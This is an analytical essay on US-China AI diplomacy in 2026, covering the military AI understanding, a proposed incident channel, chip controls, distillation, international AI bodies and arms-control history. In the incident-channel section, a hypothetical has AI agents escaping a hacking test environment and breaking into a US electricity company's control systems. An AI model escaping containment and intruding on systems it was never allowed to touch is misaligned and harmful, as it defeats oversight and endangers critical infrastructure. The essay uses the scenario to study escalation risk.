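Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives his words. He put it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
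- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These rules are quite different. A loitering munition, for example, picks its own target after a soldier launches it. Launching a single drone is hardly a major operation, so the second and third versions would not cover it. The first might, but a general could argue that the soldier was involved by launching it. None of the three clearly requires a person to approve each target. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons, so the United States probably did not intend the strictest reading.

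China's account of the meeting is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He may have meant weapons too, but the account does not mention military decisions, so it is compatible with Bessent's claim but does not confirm it. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is therefore weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both presidents affirmed and which specifies the decision it covers.

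### How an incident channel could prevent escalation

The channel is the most practical of these commitments. Suppose a Chinese company is testing how well its newest model can hack. Overnight, AI agents running on the model escape the test environment and break into an American electricity company's control systems.

1. American officials trace the intrusion to servers in China. They can't tell from the logs whether they are looking at a military attack, a crime or an accident.
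2. The Chinese company discovers the escape and tells its government.
3. Beijing sends a warning through the channel. It identifies the model and the servers, explains what the agents were built to do, and gives a time by which the company will shut them down.
4. American officials check this against their own evidence. They can see whether the traffic comes from the listed servers and whether it stops on time.
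5. If the warning holds up, they put off any retaliation and concentrate on repairs.

Without the channel, the United States might strike back at the Chinese servers. If the Chinese government had not yet heard about the escape, it would see the strike as unprovoked and might retaliate.

A rough calculation shows that a warning with details the other side can check could help much more than a general assurance. Suppose Washington at first thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely. It expects Beijing to send a detailed and accurate warning after 80% of accidents but during only 10% of deliberate attacks, because the details would help Americans stop the attack. When a warning arrives, the probability of an attack drops from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. If Beijing could easily fake such warnings and sent them during 60% of attacks, the probability would drop only to 43%.

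With the same numbers, if no warning comes, the probability of an attack rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. Once a channel exists, a government's silence makes an attack seem more likely, even when the government is silent only because the company has not told it anything. The channel could therefore make some accidents more dangerous unless domestic rules make labs report quickly.

The channel also has limits that better rules would not remove. It can't prevent an accident or a deliberate attack. A government may keep quiet if a warning would expose a secret programme or a weakness that others could exploit. When criminals run a downloaded open-weight model on rented machines, both governments may know too little to warn anyone. The channel also doesn't slow the development of the models that cause such incidents.

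For now, the channel is mainly a plan. EconoTimes found nothing in public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Commentators have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but it will be of little use until both sides know who will respond to an alert.

### Chips

While officials arranged these talks, Washington kept changing the terms on which China could buy chips. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best, to around ten Chinese companies. Each could buy up to 75,000, for a total of about 750,000. By Epoch AI's estimates, China had the equivalent of roughly two million of the older H100 at the end of 2025, so the sales could have increased its stock by more than a third.

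Under rules issued in January, the US government takes a share of the revenue from the chips, which must pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University reports that this heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden "backdoors". Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late May, and in November Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders".

The American case for controls is that advanced chips remain essential for training frontier models, and that China could use them to catch up or to strengthen its armed forces. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. Bessent also argues that the controls help diplomacy. In his view, China wants to discuss guardrails because the United States is ahead, so protecting that lead keeps China willing to talk.

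China argues that the controls and their conditions are unfair and make the United States an unreliable supplier. Fudan University argues that buying the chips on these terms would mean accepting American authority over the supply chain. It also objects that American officials blame the stalled sales on Chinese reluctance when their own conditions helped cause that reluctance. This objection has some merit, though China's wish to build up its own chipmakers would probably have kept orders down anyway.

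On November 16th, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. If Bessent is right, the restrictions strengthened the American position. But Fudan University treats chips as the most practical and easily checked test of each side's sincerity, and by that standard the United States failed just before asking for cooperation. Chinese officials are unlikely to see a safety dialogue as separate from measures meant to keep their country behind.

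### Distillation

The dispute over distillation is about much the same lead. Distillation lets a lab with few chips save computing power by learning from a model that a richer lab has already trained, which weakens the effect of the controls. Before the May summit, the White House accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three US security agencies named six companies they accused of this, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

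An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a contractual complaint, because their terms restrict customers from using their models to build competitors. The Chinese side replies that distillation is a standard technique. It is common and is not itself illegal.

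The two sides are partly answering different questions. Even if distillation is a normal method, a company can break its supplier's terms by using it on a vast scale. It is harder to establish how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Two people familiar with those developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, and Kyle Chan argues the same. The American official had an interest in blaming copying, and people close to Chinese labs have an interest in playing it down.

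The conflict is over who profits from expensive research and how long a lead lasts, and neither side's case depends much on ethics. American labs also want access to other people's data and ideas, and Chinese companies would presumably object if a rival copied their closed models. But the conflict damages trust in a way that matters for safety. A useful warning about an escaped model might have to describe how the model works and how it escaped, and a company that Washington has just accused of theft has good reason to withhold both. American labs may also hesitate to share testing methods that reveal what their newest models can do.

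### Do thin agreements build trust?

Optimists think small commitments create habits and contacts that make larger ones possible. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September measures suggested an effort to make stability more durable and institutional (quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). This is reasonable to hope for, since goodwill between two leaders can end when either leaves office.

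The record so far gives limited support to the idea that international agreements can restrain an AI arms race. The United States and China have announced an AI dialogue three times, in Geneva in 2024, in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington that September. The first dialogue lapsed after one meeting. It isn't yet clear whether the session promised in the latest announcement has taken place.

Kept promises are also not always good evidence of future restraint. In a stag hunt, a state needs confidence that its rival will hold back, and the rival's past good behaviour provides some only if a state that planned to cheat would probably have behaved differently. Both countries would keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons without a promise, and they give up almost nothing by attending a meeting. Warning the other country about an embarrassing accident with one's own AI would be much better evidence,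 because a government that cared only about winning would be tempted to hide it.

Trump's reluctance to add even modest guardrails suggests that such agreements did not take the place of real restraint, because he would not have agreed to more without them. Still, thin agreements can make it easier to put off harder ones. Bessent presented the military understanding as one of the trip's major achievements, although no joint text of it is public, and a voter who heard him might reasonably think that the two countries had settled the matter.

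The agreements have probably made escalation after an accident slightly less likely, and will reduce that risk further if officials build the channel. They were not meant to slow the race and have not done so. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make the channel usable there by naming the officials who will run it, agreeing on which incidents to report and ordering a joint drill, none of which requires them to settle their disputes over chips.

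## Can existing international AI institutions restrain competition?

The United States and China deal with each other directly, but most governments discuss AI in larger institutions. None of these institutions limits how powerful an AI system a state may build or how quickly. Only the Council of Europe has written binding rules for AI, in a convention that has not entered into force and that exempts most of what the United States and China are racing to do.

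The table applies five tests to the main bodies as they stood in late 2026.

| Body | Who belongs | Binding? | Covers military and security uses? | Who monitors | Effect on states' conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, without China or Russia | Yes, once in force | No | Members report on themselves | None visible |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | No | No | Nobody | Too early to tell |
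| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | No | No | Nobody | None visible |
| AI summits | Dozens of states, including the US and China | No | Hardly | Nobody | Helped to start national testing institutes |
| Network of institutes | Ten founders, without China | No | Tests for security risks, but not of armies' own systems | Nobody | Members test some models together |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founders, without the US or EU | Treaty, with no announced limits on AI | No announced rules | Nobody yet | None yet |

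### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and to protect courts and elections from it. They must also make AI systems open to oversight, hold someone responsible for the harm the systems do, and give victims a remedy. Each government decides for itself whether any use is bad enough to ban.

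These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, a government can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures.

Three exemptions matter most for an arms race. A government need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though those activities must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless testing them could interfere with human rights. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

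Suppose a company trains a powerful model in a country bound by the Council of Europe's AI convention. The country's intelligence agency uses it to look for weaknesses in a rival's networks, and the army installs a version in its drones. The convention would probably cover none of this, though it would apply if a welfare office used the same model to decide who gets benefits. Economic competition is also mostly outside its scope, since the Council's *Explanatory Report* (2024) states that the convention does not expressly regulate the market aspects of AI.

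Lawyers have criticised the exemptions for being vague as well as wide. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) points out that the security exemption covers private companies as well as state agencies. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who found the principles and duties so "fraught with caveats" that she seriously questioned whether anyone could enforce them. But the United States, Britain and Israel would probably not have signed without the exemptions, and a human rights treaty can be useful without covering the military.

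Monitoring is also light. Each member must set up an independent body at home to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of the members within two years and periodically after that. There are no international inspectors or penalties, and members settle disputes by negotiation.

Even these duties are not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. Even if all four had been completed on 5 December 2026, the waiting period would have delayed the start until 1 April 2027.

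The EU's conduct is the closest thing to a test so far. The EU told the Council of Europe that it would carry out the convention's duties on companies through its AI Act, which it had adopted before the convention opened for signature. It ratified the convention in May 2026 and postponed many of the act's rules on high-risk AI systems two months later. The delay broke no promise, since the convention was not in force and sets no such deadlines, but ratifying evidently did not make the EU less willing to relax its rules for the sake of competitiveness.

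China could not easily join even if it wanted to. It took no part in drafting the convention, so the existing parties would have to agree unanimously to invite it. The preamble refers to cooperation with states that "share the same values" and condemns unlawful surveillance and censorship. This wording makes the convention more meaningful for its members but leaves out China, with which most of them disagree on these issues.

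### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue where governments would discuss it. Both are open to all member states, but neither can impose binding rules, and both cover only civilian uses of AI.

The panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

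The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings on 1 July. Its *Preliminary Report* warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also warns that governments need evidence to make good rules, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the report's finding that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size every four to seven months. It also cites the report's figures for computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, of which the United States had about 75% and China about 15%.

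The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. A government can therefore accept every finding without changing its policies. The chairs were probably still right, because recommending a cap on compute, for example, would have given the US government a much better excuse to ignore the panel's science.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United Nations describes it as a platform where every country has a seat to discuss cooperation and share lessons. The discussion seems to have stayed at that level. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports general calls for inclusive governance and for turning ethics into practice, but no commitments by any state. In his opening speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres again called for controls on autonomous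 weapons, but the Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate them.

In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the forum met, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for poorer countries to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building is a reasonable priority for a country with few data centres, but a forum whose members mainly want more AI is unlikely to press the leading AI states to slow down.

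### The summits and the testing institutes

A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Each produced a non-binding statement.

| Summit | Who signed | The United States and China | Emphasis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both signed | Serious risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
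| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories | The United States did not sign | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 signatories | Both signed | Wider access to AI and its benefits |

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned at the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

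The many signatures on the New Delhi declaration are weak evidence of progress. The declaration relied on voluntary measures, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said at the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He could approve the text because it required nothing of his government. By contrast, the REAIM summits on military AI lost signatures as their statements became more specific.

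The summits came closest to restraint in Seoul, where the promises came from companies. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Many later published safety frameworks. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, while competing with the others.

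The summits' most durable product may be the national institutes that test AI models. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 ten members launched an international network of such institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Politics soon affected the names. Britain changed "safety" to "security", the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in December 2025 the network replaced "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science".

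The work continued under the new names. In a joint test, several institutes run the same questions on one model and compare their results. In the first, American, British and Singaporean staff tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the scores. Such differences would matter a great deal to a treaty, because two governments that agreed to stop at a certain level of capability would need a test that gave the same answer in both countries.

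China is not in the network, but it has had a rough counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, since 2025. Western institutes can test many Chinese models because anyone can download them, and the British and American institutes did this with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chinese testers can at most query closed American models as customers do, and they have no access to unreleased ones.

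The institutes' powers are limited at home as well. CAISI's testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are voluntary. Tanner and colleagues note that it is also unclear whether CAISI's work will connect to the voluntary early-access scheme in Trump's order of June 2026.

### China's new organisation

China now has its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories at the end of the month, including Vietnam, Iran and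 Tanzania. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) gives WAICO's aims as promoting cooperation and steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry mentions no inspections, military rules or limits on AI. In November, the ministry's spokesman said the work would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for countries of the Global South, Xinhua reported.

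Western specialists have been dismissive. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in July at which speakers called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said it had no Western members and few African ones. The criticism about African membership looks unfair, since MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African states among the original 29. The complaint about commitments is stronger, but WAICO is still setting itself up, and a country that wants training, models and computing power may not mind that it says little about restraint.

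### Rival forums

When several institutions deal with the same subject, a state can choose the one whose rules suit it. Scholars of international relations call this forum shopping. Events in the summer of 2026 provide a good example.

The United States held a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June for Pax Silica, a group it had founded six months earlier to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten new partners joined, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting AI-led growth. Less than two weeks later, Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, represented the United States at the UN Dialogue in Geneva and spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

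At its own conference in Shanghai the following week, China presented itself as a partner that would help other countries build their own AI, in contrast to an exclusive club. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) lists an action plan on the ethical governance of AI among the conference's results. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) describes a choice between a Chinese path of openness and inclusive development and an American one of export controls. This description overstates China's openness, since commercial pressure has led Chinese companies to start releasing some models in stages. It also leaves out Pax Silica, through which the United States offers its partners investment and trade.

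The United States and China thus each host a forum that requires them to give up very little. If other states press the United States at the UN to accept limits, it can point to dozens of partners that share its enthusiasm for growth, and China can answer criticism of its surveillance by pointing to an organisation in which no Western government has a vote.

Smaller states can also join more than one institution. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention, which condemns unlawful surveillance and censorship, and later signed up to WAICO. These countries have good reason not to choose just one. After the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many of Pax Silica's members wanted reassurance about access to American models, and a second supplier would help if they lost that access.

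The rivalry could even speed up the race. Washington and Beijing attract members by offering technology. Participants in the July discussion thought China had so far helped other countries more through open models than through diplomatic commitments. If so, China's influence depends partly on its labs staying close to the frontier.

Rival forums make it easier for states to refuse limits, but the main obstacle is that states do not want limits, and a single forum would not change that. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the CCW, and twelve years of talks there have not produced a ban on any autonomous weapon.

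### Different methods, equivalent results

Some researchers think this scattered system works better than it looks. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) draws on an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the G20 group of large economies. The analysis found that the bodies had similar priorities, such as accountable algorithms, data protection and help for workers, although the researchers had expected them to split along geopolitical lines.

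Turobov calls this functional equivalence. Governments can cooperate if their rules achieve the same result, even if the rules themselves are different. His main example is transparency:

- APEC, a group of Pacific economies, relies on officials to approve and oversee the use of AI.
- ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, wants people to be told when AI affects a decision about them.
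- The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms.
- The G20 sets shared principles and lets each member apply them in its own way.

He argues that all four let people examine, contest and correct decisions made with AI. He also thinks such agreement lasts longer than a negotiated deal, because it comes from common problems and does not depend on leaders getting along.

The argument is strong when the alternative is waiting for everyone to adopt one law, but Turobov's example does not quite support it. Telling a woman that an algorithm rejected her loan application does not give her a way to appeal, and an official's approval of the system beforehand may not help her at all. Four documents can share the goal of transparency and still give the people they cover quite different protection. Policy documents, like the 84 sets of ethical principles in the earlier survey, are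 also evidence only of what institutions write, and someone would have to check what the policies achieve.

Equivalence is also easier to accept in some fields than in others. Turobov recommends starting with health, education, agriculture and the climate, where one country's success costs the others little. But in an arms race, each side cares about its position relative to its rival. If the United States and China agreed to keep their public models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, American companies might test their models before release, while Chinese companies might remove dangerous material from the training data and file an assessment with the authorities. Either method would be enough if both countries' models then passed the same test. But if the two countries agreed to slow down, and one capped its chips while the other capped the size of its models, each would suspect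 the other of choosing the less restrictive cap.

The idea therefore helps most with differences in ethics and law, since neither side has to adopt the other's reasons or procedures. It does little about conflicting interests, and it may make distrust slightly worse, because cheating is harder to spot when the two sides follow different rules.

### Facts, tests and contact

These institutions can still affect the race indirectly, by changing what governments believe. In the game-theoretic models, states that expect a catastrophe to do enough harm may pause development without a treaty. A government is more likely to believe a warning from scientists of many countries than one from its rival.

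There is some evidence that governments use shared assessments of AI risk. An international group of experts, also led by Bengio, has published reports on AI safety since the Bletchley summit commissioned the first one. The group sorts risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic effects. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe said that these categories now appear in Chinese AI law and guide work on tracking risks. They spoke anonymously, and a country can adopt a list of risks without slowing its AI development. Still, their account is one of the few signs that any of this work has influenced a major power's rules.

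Common definitions would be of more practical use. The United States and China plan to set up a channel for AI incidents, but there is no public definition of what counts as one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, already has a scheme for classifying incidents, and California and New York have coordinated their own definitions. China could borrow from these without joining any Western body.

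Countries are further from sharing tests. In Geneva in July, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models, while the institutes' network continues without China. If the two efforts develop separately, an American and a Chinese laboratory could test the same model and reach different conclusions. Jointly testing a model that anyone can download would be a cheap way to measure how much their results differ, without requiring either country to reveal secrets.

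Regular contact is the most modest of these benefits. Officials who have met before can settle a misunderstanding faster, and the UN meetings give smaller countries a say that they lack in talks between Washington and Beijing. But participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two powers first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open model. The UN panel also has only a three-year term, and the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

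## What does earlier arms control show?

None of the institutions that deal with AI limits what a state may build, but states have accepted such limits on other weapons. Shared ethics was neither necessary nor sufficient for arms control to work. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union saw each other's political systems as a menace, yet they let each other's officers inspect their missile bases. Both also joined a treaty that calls germ weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", but the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history.

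| Treaty | Main terms | How members check | Worst failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New START (2010) | Equal limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites, data exchanges, inspections | Russia stopped inspections in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No biological weapons | No inspections | Secret Soviet programme |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Five states may keep nuclear weapons, and the other members may not have them | International inspections | North Korea's bomb |
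| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | No anti-personnel mines | Mainly members' own reports | Five European states left in 2025 and 2026 |

### Inspections between enemies

The superpowers began with limits they could check from a distance. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against such missiles. Inspectors came later, with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of missiles, and the START treaty of 1991.

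New START was the last in the series. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* sets out its terms. Each country could deploy 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and the warhead limit was 74% below START's. Each could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year. An American check on a Russian missile went roughly like this:

1. Russia gave the United States a list of how many warheads each deployed missile carried.
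2. American inspectors arrived at a base and chose one missile.
3. The Russians covered the warheads, so that the inspectors could not study their design.
4. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the number with the list.

A few inspections could deter a good deal of cheating. If Russia had overloaded a tenth of its missiles and the Americans had checked ten at random each year, they would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one violation in the first year and an 88% chance within two years.

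The United States and Russia both announced that they had met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and in February 2023 Russia formally suspended them along with data exchanges. Putin would resume them only if Washington ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms talks, according to Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. American officials then became less sure what Russia was doing. Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes their finding that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024.

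New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied. In *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, Liang (2026) reports that American officials wanted a deal that also covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. Neither objection was about ethics, and better inspections would not have resolved either one. The United States had left the ABM Treaty in 2002 for a similar reason, because it wanted defences against missiles from countries other than Russia.

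No negotiations on a successor had begun by December. Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five main nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

Enemies can accept limits on arms for several reasons, none of which requires shared values. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) names disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three through the ABM Treaty. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) adds that the superpowers wanted to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics.

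Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its rivals want to overturn it. This claim goes too far, since Soviet leaders also hoped to change the world order and still destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty. But a state that expects to gain from instability does have less reason to sign an agreement.

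### The trade-off between transparency and security

Most proposed arms limits never became treaties. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling because two states that arm against each other often end up with the same balance of power they could have agreed on without the expense of arming. They think the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. They argue that states resist inspection because inspectors also see things that would help an attacker.

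In their model, state B can arm and state A can watch it. Without a deal, B arms and A may respond by attacking or by arming too, which costs both of them. A deal avoids this cost, and A can use the saving to reward B for holding back. Leaving out the model's small discount on future payoffs, B will keep the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here S is the saving from the deal, k is what an attempt to arm costs B, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A punished B. A learns of any successful attempt, and τ is the chance that it detects an unsuccessful one. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating and the right side is its expected gain.

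Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. If they fight now, A gets 60, B gets 30 and the fighting destroys the other 10. A new weapon would raise B's share from 30 to 60, and an attempt to build it costs 1. If the chance of success is 20%, B expects to gain 5 by cheating, and A must be able to detect at least 37.5% of failed attempts. If the chance is 30%, B expects to gain 8, and A must be able to detect about 71%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement, and it is higher for a weapon that a state can build quickly.

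The states need inspections only if satellites and spies can't meet the requirement. Inspections must also not leave B too vulnerable to attack. B could expel the inspectors and try to arm, and with a 20% chance of success that option is worth about 35 to it. B won't accept a deal worth less than that, so A can get at most 65. If the inspectors' discoveries raised the value of an attack to A from 60 to 70, A would rather attack than keep the deal. B can foresee this and will refuse the inspections. A deal that relies on inspections is possible only if some level of access reveals enough to deter cheating without making B too vulnerable.

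Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion in 2003. The security office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspections of his palaces would have revealed how to reach him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving inspectors more access would endanger the regime. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons.

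Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check the limits. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so limits on air forces needed inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

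The Cold War provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. Intermediate-range (INF) missiles moved on trucks, so satellites could not keep track of them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. In later talks it proposed a sensor at one Soviet factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders also came to think that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken their defences.

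This evidence is strong on why states refuse inspections, particularly where it comes from private records. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and other factors changed too, such as Mikhail Gorbachev coming to power before the INF Treaty. The theory also explains little about the end of New START. The treaty's inspections had protected both sides' secrets for years, and the two governments let it lapse over other disputes.

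### A moral ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It has 189 parties, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The convention provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

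The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

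The chance of detection was low because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for bombs. Soviet officials also reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating. Inspections might have corrected that belief, but moral condemnation did not. American compliance is also weak evidence for the power of ethics, because Richard Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969, when the United States had a large nuclear arsenal and his advisers saw little military use for germs.

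States later spent six years negotiating an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. This is very close to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The convention has still been of some use, because no government now openly defends having these weapons, so a state that wants them has to hide the work and risk exposure.

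### An unequal bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons but promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return they get help with civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours are not building bombs.

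About 190 states accepted the terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is part of the reason. American protection also gave allies such as Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and both superpowers pressed smaller states not to build one. The superpowers could cooperate on this during the Cold War because each gained from keeping the number of nuclear states small.

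Inspections had mixed results. The IAEA missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 because it mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. In 1992 its samples showed that North Korea had probably produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused further access, announced in 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suspended the withdrawal, and left in 2003. Other governments had 14 years of warning but did not stop it from testing a bomb in 2006. Finke notes that many members do not recognise the withdrawal, and found no other state that had used the treaty's exit clause.

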